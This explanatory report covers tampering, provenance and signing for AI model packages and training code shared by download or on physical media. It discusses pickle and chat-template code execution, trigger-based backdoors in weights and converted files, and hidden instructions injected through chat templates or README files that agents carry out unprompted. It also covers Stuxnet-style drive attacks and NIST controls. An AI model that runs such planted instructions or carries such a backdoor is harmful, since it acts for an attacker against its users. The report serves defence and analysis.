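# Trained Models and Training Code on Storage Media: Tampering, Provenance and Signing

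## What is on the medium when a model is shared

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine its outputs. Smaller files describe the network, specify how to split text into pieces it can process and how to format conversations, and sometimes contain program code. Together these files form the model package, which is everything shipped so that someone else can use the model. People share packages by download or on USB drives, hard disks and optical discs. These drives and discs are storage media, and so is the server disk that holds a package for download. People share training instructions in the same ways. These are the code, settings, data, data order and software environment that determine how training proceeds.

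Most sharing runs through public sites. The best known, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. A package from such a site can do harm by running hidden code on the machine that loads it, or by supplying a model that misbehaves but leaves the machine clean. Joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC NZ, March 2026), covers both dangers. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses, according to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025).

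Patent lawyers call a disk with a program on it a "computer-readable storage medium" or "data carrier". The American usage arose because patent examiners treated bare instructions as printed matter, like words on paper, which nobody could patent. Applicants therefore claimed the disk that held the instructions, since a disk is a manufactured article. Gary Beauregard and three co-inventors did this for a program that fills in polygons on a screen (*Manufactures Within §101* reprints part of the claim). The patent office's appeal board rejected the claim in August 1994. The order in the Federal Circuit's *In Re Gary M. Beauregard* (1995) records the office's concession on appeal that an inventor can patent a program stored on a physical object, such as a floppy disk. With nothing left to dispute, the court sent the case back without ruling on the question. American drafters later added the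 word "non-transitory", after the same court ruled out patents on passing signals. The European Patent Office's *Claims directed to computer-implemented inventions* accepts a similar form, a medium comprising instructions "which, when executed by a computer, cause the computer to carry out" a method. That wording fits any disk with a suitable program on it, whether or not the program is safe or starts by itself.

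### From the trainer to the user

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, reached users in a typical way. Alibaba published the trained weights. A separate publisher, known as bartowski, converted them to GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models on personal computers. Bartowski then quantised them, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. Users download the smaller file from Hugging Face and run it with a program such as llama.cpp. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, retraced these steps and found that most people who run models locally use a converted file like this one rather than the weights the trainer released.

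Trainers can alter everything, and so can anyone who breaks into their systems. Meiklejohn and colleagues identify eight points of attack, from the source code to the model's use. Five come before the model is finished. An attacker can submit an unauthorised change to the source code, break into the repository that holds it, or have the trainer work from a modified copy. An attacker can also compromise the training process itself or a dependency, which is outside software that the training code relies on. The other three points are the upload, the model hub and the use of a compromised model.

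Converters read the weights and write a new file, so they can change any of the weights. They usually also supply the tokenizer, the chat template and the calibration statistics that guide the rounding of the weights. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and counted 61 publishers. Even an honest conversion changes the file's bytes, so a user cannot check the converted file by comparing it with the trainer's release.

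A distributor stores the package and hands it over. The distributor may be the company that runs the hub, the operator of a mirror site or a colleague who copies a folder to a drive. Distributors can replace, add or remove any file, or supply an outdated version, without any knowledge of machine learning.

Users choose the loader, the program that reads the package and rebuilds the model in memory, and decide how much it is allowed to do. Some then retrain the model on their own data and publish the result, which makes them the trainer for the next user. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Code in more than 5,000 open-source repositories referred to these models, and other people had built 419 further models from them. One flagged sentiment classifier had 655,000 downloads. The researchers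 also searched for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included a check on a model's origin. This finding covers only automated checks, because checks that developers make by hand before downloading would not appear in such files.

### The parts of a model package

Most packages on Hugging Face share a layout. According to the documentation for Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, a single loading command can fetch the configuration, vocabulary and weights. A machine treats these files quite differently from one another.

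| Part | Where it usually sits | What it does | Data or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors` or a `.gguf` file | Supplies the learned numbers | Data, though some older formats can also carry code |
| Network structure | A library on the user's machine, or a Python file in the package | Defines the sequence of calculations | Code |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Gives the number of layers, their sizes and various options | Data |
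| Generation settings | `generation_config.json` | Sets how the model picks each next word and when it stops | Data |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` and `tokenizer_config.json` | Turns text into numbered pieces and back | Data |
| Chat template | Usually inside `tokenizer_config.json` | Formats each conversation before the model reads it | Code, in a small language |
| Loading code | A library, or Python files in the package | Rebuilds the model in memory | Code |
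| Model card | `README.md` | Describes the model to people | Text |

A large model's weights span several files. In an example from Hugging Face's Hub documentation, an index file lists which of four weight files holds each layer of a 16-gigabyte model. Replacing any one of these weight files changes the model. The four files use safetensors, a format for storing weights. Older packages often use pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, and loading a pickle file can run code.

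*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that a loader needs the configuration to rebuild the network before it can put the weights in place. The configuration does not contain the code for the network's calculations, which has to come from elsewhere. Many loaders have built-in code for a fixed list of network types and reject all others. For a type that Transformers does not know, the user can set the option `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads Python files from the model's repository and executes them, as the programmer jifengwu2k (2026) notes in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*. A configuration file can also be harmful, even though it is data. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on malicious configurations that trigger code during loading while the model file stays unchanged.

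Chat templates are easy to overlook because they are programs stored in what looks like a settings file. A template puts a conversation into the exact layout the model was trained to take, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. For each message, the simple example in Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* writes a marker for the speaker, the text and an end marker. It then writes the marker that opens the model's reply. Templates are written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions, and some run to 100 lines or more. They can also call a function that returns the current date, so an author could write a template that behaves one way today and another way next month.

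Packaging standards do not sort these parts for the user. ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), wraps models in the format that server operators already use for software and treats model files as "opaque binaries" (CNCF, 2025). GGUF puts weights, tokenizer, chat template and metadata into one file. In both cases, the file's name does not show whether the file contains a program.

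### The parts of a set of training instructions

Trainers often publish the training instructions separately from the model, or only in part. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, lists 17 components of a complete release, from training data to documentation. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a model with 120 billion parameters, describes a typical split: some repositories hold only weights and tokenizer files, while another holds the model code, training scripts, settings and file lists. Anyone who wants to repeat the training must supply their own data and hardware. The release described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also includes the datasets.

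The training script is code that feeds examples to the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights. The settings, such as the size of each adjustment, are data that the script reads, but changing one number can spoil a model. The training examples are also data, and they determine what the model learns. NCSC NZ warns that poisoned examples can teach a model to respond maliciously to one specific feature of its input.

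The order of the training data affects the final weights because each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. *OPEN-1B* (2026) does not store this order as a list of positions but computes it from a seed, a starting number for a random number generator, and from manifests, which list the files in the collection. Each source of text is divided into shards. A generator started from (seed, H(source), epoch) shuffles the shards, where H(source) is a fingerprint of the source's name and the epoch counts passes through the data. Another generator, started from (seed, H(source), epoch, shard), shuffles the documents within each shard. An auditor with the seed, the manifests and the text can rebuild the exact sequence on a single machine. An attacker can reorder the whole run by changing the seed.

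Software versions affect the arithmetic in training. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) records the exact versions of 129 software packages and the model of graphics processor, but does not guarantee that a second run would produce identical weights, because some operations on that hardware vary from run to run. With care, trainers can make a run repeatable on one platform and one software release, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this is not generally guaranteed across different processors or versions. Although the list of versions is data, the packages it names are code and run with the same access to the machine as the training script.

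### Hashes, signatures and other basic terms

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on attacks through shared models, describes a published image model whose file no longer matched the hash listed beside it. The paper speculates that the publisher had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. A mismatch proves that the bytes differ, but does not show whether the cause is an attack, an update or a damaged disk.

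A digital signature is a value, made with a secret key, that lets anyone check who vouched for a hash. Suppose a trainer signs the hash of a weights file and a user receives the file on a USB drive. The user computes the hash of that copy and checks the trainer's signature against it. *Sentry* (2025) outlines this procedure for machine learning files.

Provenance is the record of where a model came from and how its makers produced it. For example, the model card for bartowski's conversion of Qwen3.5-0.8B names the llama.cpp release used for the conversion and links to the calibration text. Liu and Tsai found that the card omits a compiler setting that can change the resulting bytes.

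Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to a file that alters what the file does for the people who rely on it. For example, copying a package and adding a line to its chat template so that every conversation opens with a hidden instruction is tampering, even though the weights are intact.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a backdoored model might read road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. Ordinary testing would miss the fault unless a tester happened to try the sticker.

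### Three adversaries

An interceptor alters a genuine package on its way from publisher to user. The interceptor might be an intruder at the hub, a dishonest mirror operator or someone with temporary access to the drive. Because the publisher's original still exists, comparing the package with it exposes the change. A signature lets users check for changes without having the original, but only in the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and metadata. The attack in that paper worked through the unsigned files, and would fail if publishers signed the entire package and users verified all of it.

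An impersonator leaves the genuine package unchanged and offers a false one with a name similar enough to mislead a hurried user. Nguyen and colleagues point to earlier research on malicious repositories disguised as popular models. An impersonator can sign the false package with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. Signing protects users only if they know whose signature to expect and check for it.

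A package can have the right name, a matching hash and a valid signature and still contain harmful content, either because its publisher is malicious or because an attacker controls an honest publisher's account or computers without the publisher's knowledge. NCSC NZ cautions that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. It cites a 2024 case in which users of a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it. Liu and Tsai observe that a malicious converter can add a backdoor to a quantised model and sign it as validly as an honest converter could, and that the trainer's signature on the original weights does not extend to the new file. An honest converter does not protect users from a malicious trainer, since a faithful conversion of malicious weights passes every check on the conversion.

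## When a stored file counts as self-executing

A stored file is self-executing if its ordinary use, with no further decision by the user, makes the machine run operations that the file's author chose from an open-ended set. Ordinary use means opening, loading or processing the file for its intended purpose, with a program that people normally use for it. The set is open-ended when the author can combine steps freely, as in a programming language. A configuration file that selects one of 50 network types is not self-executing, because the loader's developers wrote all 50 and the file's author only picked one.

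The words "no further decision" exclude files whose code runs only after the user agrees to run it. That agreement can cover code the user has never seen. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) warns that setting the Transformers option `trust_remote_code` lets the repository's owner run any Python code on the user's machine. The user makes this decision once, in a line of a script. If the owner later changes the code, the same script can download and run the new version without asking, unless the user has specified a particular version. The repository's Python files are then self-executing for that script.

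### The program that reads the file

Whether a stored file is self-executing depends on the program that reads it and that program's settings. The Python interpreter runs a script that a text editor only displays. A pickle file can run code when Python loads it, but not when it is copied to another drive.

Machine learning libraries usually offer more than one way to save and load a model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a range from saving only the weights, which are largely data, to saving whole objects, which may recreate executable objects when the file is loaded. Keras supports both and has a setting, `safe_mode`, intended to restrict unsafe loading. When it is off, Keras may run code from a file that it would otherwise block.

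Such settings can fail. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study by researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, reports several previously unknown flaws in frameworks that advertise these settings. The flaws let a model file run arbitrary code. The study concludes that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. It also surveyed users and found that they tended to trust the settings.

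### Exploits, ordinary programs and stored malware

Some files exploit a bug in the program that opens them to run operations chosen by the file's author. A malformed image, for example, might make a viewer overwrite part of its own memory with instructions from the file. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats such an exploit as a program that runs on a "weird machine", the collection of bugs and ordinary features in the target that an attacker can combine to produce unexpected computation. Sergey Bratus, a co-author of the article, introduced the term, according to *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), and researchers have since found weird machines even in the data that programs use to handle errors.

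Fixing the bug that an exploit relies on stops the exploit and leaves genuine files working. Pickle runs code because its designers made function calls part of the format, and removing that ability would break the files that depend on it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a weird machine can include features that work as intended. A file that relies only on such features counts as self-executing, even if the designers of the program that reads it never imagined a malicious use.

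An installer also runs its author's operations, but the user who starts it has decided to run a program, even if they are badly mistaken about what it does. Someone who loads a model to use its weights has not decided to run a program.

A file can also carry malware without running it. An attacker could hide the bytes of a malicious program in the last digits of a model's weights, where the loader would read them as slightly altered numbers. The malware stays inactive until some other program extracts and starts it, so investigators who find such a file also need to look for that program.

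### Hard cases

A Python pickle file is the clearest case of a self-executing file. It stores a serialised object as steps for rebuilding it, and these can include calls to functions that the file's author names. Python's ordinary loader makes the calls as it reads the file, so the file is self-executing for that loader.

A chat template counts as self-executing because the loader runs the loops and conditions its author wrote, and does so at every request. It still counts if the loader restricts it to producing text. That restriction stops the template from deleting files, but its author can still use it to add a hidden instruction to every conversation.

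A training script is usually a program that someone knowingly starts. On a shared cluster, a researcher submits the script to a scheduler, the software that allots processors to waiting jobs, and the script may start hours later. The delay doesn't make the script self-executing, because the researcher decided to run that script. If the scheduler instead runs whatever script it finds in a shared folder each night, the script is self-executing for that scheduler, because nobody decides to run a new version when the file changes. Anyone who can replace the file can then have their own operations run.

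Llamafile, a Mozilla project, combines a model's weights and the software that runs them in one executable file. *Introducing llamafile* (Tunney, 2023) gives the example of a 4-gigabyte GGUF file, which the tool converts into a program that runs on six operating systems without installation. The weights, which are only data in the GGUF file, become part of that program. A llamafile is self-executing for someone who finds it on a drive labelled "model" and opens it expecting a file of weights, but not for a user who launches it knowing that it is a program. The format suits machines without a network connection, a use that Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* mentions, and files often reach such machines on a drive.

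A README is plain text to a human reader, but an AI agent (a language model connected to tools such as a command line) may carry out the set-up instructions in it. If the agent runs commands without asking, the README is self-executing relative to that agent, because its author has chosen operations from an open-ended set and the user has decided nothing further. It is less dependable than a script, since an interpreter carries out every valid line, whereas an agent may refuse or misread an instruction. How often agents refuse therefore matters, and *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from Schneier on Security, argues that language models are far more gullible than people and fall for flattery and false urgency. Reading the file first may not protect the user. Von Hippel and Miyazono's *Research Report* on AI security (2025) cites an attack that put invisible characters into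 configuration files and so led AI systems to write malicious code.

The remaining case is a weights-only file, such as one in the safetensors format. The loader places the file's numbers in a network whose calculations are defined outside the file. Under the definition, this file does not count as self-executing, but there is a serious argument that it should.

### Whether weights are a program

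The argument has four premises:

1. A program is a set of instructions that a computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way.
2. A network's weights, together with its structure, determine how a computer turns each input into an output.
3. Instructions are still instructions if a training process produced them and no person wrote them.
4. They are also still instructions if other software has to interpret them, as Python scripts need an interpreter.

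A trained network is therefore a program. Anyone who uses a model would then be running a program made by whoever set its weights, and every model would seem to be self-executing.

A network with a single artificial neuron shows why the argument is appealing. The neuron takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let both weights equal 1. If b is −1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes "and". If b is −0.5, a single 1 is enough, so the neuron computes "or". Changing one stored number changes the logic, much as editing a line of code can.

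The usual reply is that the loader applies only fixed arithmetic to the weights. In the example, the machine performs two multiplications, two additions and a comparison whatever the value of b. A typical layer of a large network computes f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W is a table of weights, b is a list of other learned numbers called biases, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The library's developers chose these steps and their order. The file's author supplies W and b, and no values of W and b can make the formula open a file or contact a server.

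The weights have some influence over which steps run, but every available step comes from a closed list that the developers wrote. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the weights determine which of them process each piece of text. The weights also influence when a reply ends, and so how many times the calculation repeats.

The reply does not dispute the premises. A trained network may well be a program in the broad sense of the first premise, but the definition requires an author who chooses the machine's operations from an open-ended set, and the network's author does not do this. A chat template differs because its author writes the steps directly. Weights can still cause harm, since their author can train in a backdoor, but only through the model's outputs.

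A model's outputs can do much more when they drive tools. A model calls a tool by producing text in an agreed form, and the surrounding software recognises the text and runs the tool. In an example from von Hippel and Miyazono, the text names a tool called `get_weather` and gives San Francisco as the location. The arithmetic inside the model is as fixed as before, but the surrounding software treats its result as a command. A weather tool can do little beyond reporting the weather, but if a tool accepts any program code, whoever set the weights can train the model to issue commands of their choosing. When the software runs those commands without the user's approval, the weights-only file is self-executing relative to the whole agent, although it remains plain data to the loader.

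This arrangement was already common in 2025. Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, told von Hippel and Miyazono that 32.7% of its customers' requests involved tool calls. The two researchers report that tools typically ran on the same server as the rest of the application, and that the popular model services did not isolate them by default. They recommend either setting enforceable rules, such as barring a database tool from deleting data, or running the tool on a temporary copy of the database. Strict rules can again limit the operations to a fixed set. Asking the user to approve each command restores the missing decision only if the user reads the commands.

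### Emotional Perception AI in the UK courts

British courts have ruled in a patent dispute on whether a trained neural network is a program. The company Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system in which a neural network recommends music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application in 2022 because the law excludes "programs for computers … as such" from patents. The High Court disagreed in 2023, holding that the network was not a program, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal defined a computer as "a machine which processes information" and identified the network's weights and biases as the program.

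The company argued before the Supreme Court that a computer must have a central processor that carries out a sequence of logical instructions, and that a neural network contains no such sequence. The court rejected this argument, which is close to the fixed-arithmetic reply, in February 2026. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce desired manipulations of data, and a neural network meets this description whatever hardware it runs on. However, the judges found the Court of Appeal's definition of a computer too broad because it would include smoke detectors and basic ovens.

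The judges also accepted the premise about training. According to SCC Online's *Inside Landmark UK Supreme Court Ruling*, they considered it irrelevant whether a person wrote the weights or machine learning generated them. They counted the weights and biases as instructions, along with the network's layout, number of layers and activation functions (the f in the formula above). The program is thus the whole network, even if a manufacturer has frozen the weights into a circuit, as IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026) notes. On this reasoning, a file that holds only weights contains part of a program. The ruling does not settle whether such a file is self-executing, because under patent law it does not matter who starts a program or what else it can do to the machine.

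The company nevertheless won its appeal. Its claims involved hardware, and the court held that this was enough to make the invention more than a program "as such". The judges did not decide how to identify which features count as technical, or whether this invention was new and inventive. They sent those questions back to the UKIPO, which refused the application again on 1 October 2026. As Uzbeck and Bell explain in *Emotional Perception* (2026), the hearing officer reasoned that a "semantically better" recommendation is better only in the user's subjective view and is not a technical result. The method for identifying technical features is still unsettled. Lewis Silkin's *Thriller At The UKIPO* (2026) criticises the officer for not assessing the training features one by one, which a colleague had done for another invention's features in July.

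### Why expressive formats are hard to check

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language with an exact grammar. The code that reads the input must recognise that language and reject everything else. LangSec researchers hold that the more a format can express, the harder it is to check.

Sassaman and colleagues base this view on the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the computing power needed to recognise them. Fixed-length records are at the bottom, and a checker with a small, fixed amount of memory can handle them. Formats that allow nesting, such as JSON, also require the checker to track which brackets are still open. The most expressive formats amount to general programming languages, and no procedure can work out in every case what an input in such a format will do, just as no procedure can determine for every program whether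 it will stop. A checker can still judge many individual files correctly, but it must sometimes miss a harmful file, refuse a harmless one or fail to give an answer.

The researchers therefore advise designers to give a format no more power than it needs. Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson applied this idea to SQL, the database query language, in 2005, recommending that each application define a small, safe subset of SQL and accept nothing else. A weights-only format follows the same principle. It can express names, sizes and numbers, which a loader can check completely, but not function calls. A README is at the other extreme, because plain English has no grammar that separates safe instructions from dangerous ones. *CBCL* (2026) applies LangSec to messages between AI agents by limiting the complexity of the language they use.

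LangSec also requires that programs handling the same input interpret it the same way. Sassaman and colleagues describe a website certificate, the file that proves a site's identity to a browser, with several names in a field meant for one. The OpenSSL library read only the first name, Internet Explorer also accepted two banks' addresses from the list, and Firefox accepted the certificate for any site. Similarly, if a scanner checks a model file but interprets its bytes differently from the loader that later opens it, the scanner may approve a file with a harmful part that only the loader reads.

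Bratus goes further in Dark Reading's *Taming Bad Inputs Means Taking Aim At 'Weird Machines'*, arguing that code handling complex data is indistinguishable from a machine that the data programs, "making any input a program". On that view, every file is self-executing to some degree, and the definition marks the point where the author can compose the steps freely. A simple format lowers the risk on either view, but its rules cover only a file's form, so a weights file can follow all of them and still contain a backdoor.

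## What changes when a model travels on a physical medium

A model package on a drive contains the same files as a downloaded one, and a flaw in the loader is equally dangerous to the user either way. Carrying the package by hand changes who can alter it on the way. It also adds a risk from the drive itself, which can be used to attack a computer even if every model file on it is genuine.

### Why people still carry models by hand

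Some computers have no connection to outside networks, an arrangement known as an air gap. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, keeps its computers off the wider internet. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the company's o3 model there in locked metal briefcases. By August, the laboratory was running o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

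Cloudera, a data software company, gives instructions for moving models onto isolated networks in *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment*. An administrator downloads the model on a connected machine, transfers the files by hand and uploads them to internal storage. The instructions include no step for checking that the files arrived unchanged.

Factories and power plants often isolate the computers that control their machinery, known as operational technology (OT). Staff use portable media to update equipment on these networks and to retrieve logs for diagnosis, according to NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide from the US standards agency. Hospitals also isolate some scanners and older equipment, so a model that reads medical images may have to arrive on a drive.

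People also carry data because a network link is too slow or because they want to avoid notice. Both reasons were factors in a 2025 case.

### The hard drives flown to Malaysia

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase (Huang and Lin, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, Wall Street Journal, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the Journal did not name, had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia with advanced Nvidia chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. The engineers later returned home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

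Some later reports gave a far larger total. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took 80 terabytes as the content of each of the 60 drives and reported 4.8 petabytes. TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* also wrote of petabytes. The Journal gave 80 terabytes as the total for all the drives, or about 1.3 terabytes each, which is an ordinary amount. The largest hard disks on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes, so 60 of them could not have held 4.8 petabytes.

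The engineers flew because they expected an online transfer to take months. At a steady 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days, so their estimate is plausible for a modest connection. At ten times that speed, it would take about a week. Transfer time does not explain why they would carry the results home, because 500 gigabytes would take only about 11 hours at the slower speed.

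They split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The year before, they had packed them in a single piece of luggage. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, but added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law.

Nobody reported any tampering with the drives, but anyone who could open a suitcase unnoticed had a chance to alter the training data. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program because they knew that major changes would be hard once the drives had left China.

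### Attacks that belong to the medium

Older versions of Windows had a convenience feature called Autorun, which looked for a file named `autorun.inf` on a newly inserted disc or drive and could start whatever program the file specified. A disc that used Autorun was self-executing, since the user only had to insert it.

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* analyses a CD that used Autorun to attack scientists who had attended a conference in Houston in 2009. The organisers had sent out a disc of photographs. The program on the infected disc tried to exploit three flaws in Windows, two of them unpatched at the time, to gain full control of the computer. It then played the slideshow the recipient expected and installed spying software.

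*How “Omnipotent” Hackers Tied to NSA Hid for 14 Years* (Goodin, 2015) reports that someone apparently altered the Houston disc in the post, and that the same group had done something similar to an Oracle database installation CD in 2002 or 2003. Kaspersky found that the attackers probably built the starting program specially for the Houston disc, which fits this account but does not establish where the swap took place. The same kind of substitution works equally well for a drive of model weights and doesn't require breaking into the publisher's computers.

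When someone plugs in a USB device, the device reports what kind of device it is, and the computer normally accepts that report. A device that looks like a flash drive can therefore identify itself as a keyboard and type commands as if the user were typing them. It can also work as a drive at the same time and hold an untouched model package. Scanning the files doesn't detect the attack, because it is in the device's controller chip, and turning off Autorun doesn't prevent it.

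A drive keeps the version someone copied to it, even if the publisher later corrects the chat template or withdraws the model. An attacker can exploit this without technical skill by supplying an old, genuine version with a known weakness. The old version matches its own published hash, and its signature still verifies offline, so the recipient also needs to find out which version is current.

### Stuxnet

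Stuxnet was malware built to sabotage industrial equipment, and about 60% of the computers it infected were in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (final version, February 2011) explains how it reached isolated machines. The malware targeted the Windows computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Most of these computers had no network connection, so staff moved data to and from them on removable drives.

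Early versions of Stuxnet used Autorun. The attackers built one file that was both the program and the `autorun.inf` file that started it. Windows skipped any part of the file that it could not read as Autorun commands, so it skipped the program and ran the commands at the end. Those commands also added a second "Open" entry to the drive's menu, which ran Stuxnet and then opened the drive.

A version of Stuxnet from March 2010 exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts. It put four shortcut files on the drive, each aimed at different versions of Windows. When someone viewed the folder, Windows ran the malware, which then hid its own files. SecurityWeek's *LNK Exploits* notes that disabling Autorun did not help and that the victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August. After infecting three computers from a drive, Stuxnet deleted itself from that drive,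 leaving less for investigators to find.

Stuxnet also infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. Opening an infected project ran the malware. These files are the closest parallel to a model package, because staff had a good reason to carry them to another machine and open them there.

Symantec suggests that a contractor or insider first brought Stuxnet into its targets, perhaps on a drive, but labels this speculation. There is firmer evidence that drives spread it. Every copy recorded the computers it had infected, and at one organisation three first infections occurred on the same day in May 2010. Symantec attributes them to someone plugging one USB stick into three computers.

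The attackers signed some of Stuxnet's components with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. The issuer revoked the certificates in July 2010, but a computer without a network connection cannot automatically receive notice of a revocation.

### How often drives carry malware now

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that between April and June 2026, the company's security software blocked threats from removable media on 0.24% of the industrial computers running it, compared with 2.84% for email and 7.61% for the internet. The share for removable media was the lowest in the three years covered. By region, it was highest in Africa, at 1.11%, and lowest in Australia and New Zealand, at 0.04%. Most of the worms and viruses were variants of malware from around 2010 or modern programs that mine cryptocurrency.

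These percentages do not mean that a drive is 30 times safer than a download, because Kaspersky ICS CERT counts computers on which its software blocked something, without adjusting for how many drives people plugged in. The data come from customers who agreed to share it over a network, so fully isolated machines, which depend most on drives, are probably under-represented. The count also excludes malware that the software failed to recognise.

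Help Net Security's *Ransomware and USB attacks are hammering OT systems* reports that one in four incidents handled by Honeywell's response team involved someone connecting a USB device. Honeywell, which supplies industrial equipment and scanning stations for removable media, also checked more than 31 million files on removable media with its scanning system and blocked nearly 5,000 threats, or about one for every 6,200 files. Both findings can be true because infected files can be rare on drives and still account for many of the incidents serious enough to need a response team.

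Neither company reports separately on AI models, and little of the evidence on physical media concerns them. The accounts from Los Alamos and Malaysia describe the journeys but include no test of whether the recipients would have noticed an altered file. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving technicians drives with a harmless change to a chat template and recording how many found it and which check revealed it.

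### The controls in NIST SP 1334

NIST's September 2025 guide, Special Publication 1334, covers portable media in general and mentions neither AI models nor devices that imitate keyboards. It lists controls without matching each one to an attack, but the match is fairly clear from how each control works.

| Control | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and managing the organisation's own media, and distrusting all others | Planted drives and keyboard devices | Tampering with an approved drive |
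| Encryption, by the device or of the stored data | Theft, and deliberate changes by people without the key | Changes by anyone who has the key |
| A ban on media without express authorisation | Planted drives | Misuse by authorised staff |
| Procedures for preparing, using, storing, wiping and destroying media | Stale copies and lost drives | Anything the procedures omit |
| Logs of the user, system, serial number and time | Substitution, if the serial number is wrong | A device that reports a false serial number |
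| Staff training | Planted drives | A convincing substitute |
| Secure storage | Alteration or substitution between uses | Attacks in transit |
| An inventory and labels | Substitution and mix-ups | A copied label |
| Disabling unnecessary ports | Automatic execution and keyboard devices | Ports that staff still need |
| Lists of permitted devices or programs | Keyboard devices, and unknown programs on the drive | A device with a copied identity, or code that a permitted program runs |
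| Malware scans before and after use | Known malware | New malware and altered weights |
| Reformatting before use on other equipment | Leftover malware and stale files | A reprogrammed controller chip |
| Write protection when staff only need to read | Malware that spreads from a computer to the drive, and later alteration | Changes made earlier |
| Disabling Autorun | Automatic execution through Autorun | Flaws such as the one in Windows shortcuts |
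| Alerts when someone inserts media or transfers data | Unauthorised drives and theft of weights | A device that appears only as a keyboard |
| Encryption or a locked container for transport | Theft and substitution in transit | People with the key |
| A hash check when files move between organisations | Substitution and alteration | Changes made before anyone computed the hash |
| Wiping before disposal | Recovery of weights from a discarded drive | Copies kept elsewhere |

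Of these controls, only the hash check would directly reveal that someone had changed only the weights. The guide does not specify where the expected hash should come from. If the hash is on the same drive as the model, an attacker can replace both.

Existing safeguards offer little protection against stale copies. NIST's suggested labels show who may use a drive, on which system and for what purpose, but not the version of its contents. An organisation that moves models on drives could add the version and the date when someone last checked it against the publisher's current release.

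### One drive, five pairs of hands

Suppose a developer sends a fault-detection model to a power station with an isolated control network. A release engineer copies the model package to an encrypted drive and seals the drive in a numbered bag. A courier delivers the bag, and a storekeeper holds it for a week. A technician then opens it, unlocks the drive and runs a malware scan on a separate computer. An operator copies the package to the isolated network and loads the model.

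Meanwhile, the station's security officer gets the package's hash from the developer's website. Just before loading, the officer compares it with a hash of the copy on the isolated network. Suppose one of the five people alters some weights so that the model overlooks a particular fault.

| Who alters the weights | Malware scan reveals it? | Seal reveals it? | Encryption reveals it? | Separate hash reveals it? |
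|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | No | No, the engineer seals the bag afterwards | No, the engineer encrypts the altered copy | Yes, if the developer computed the hash from the original |
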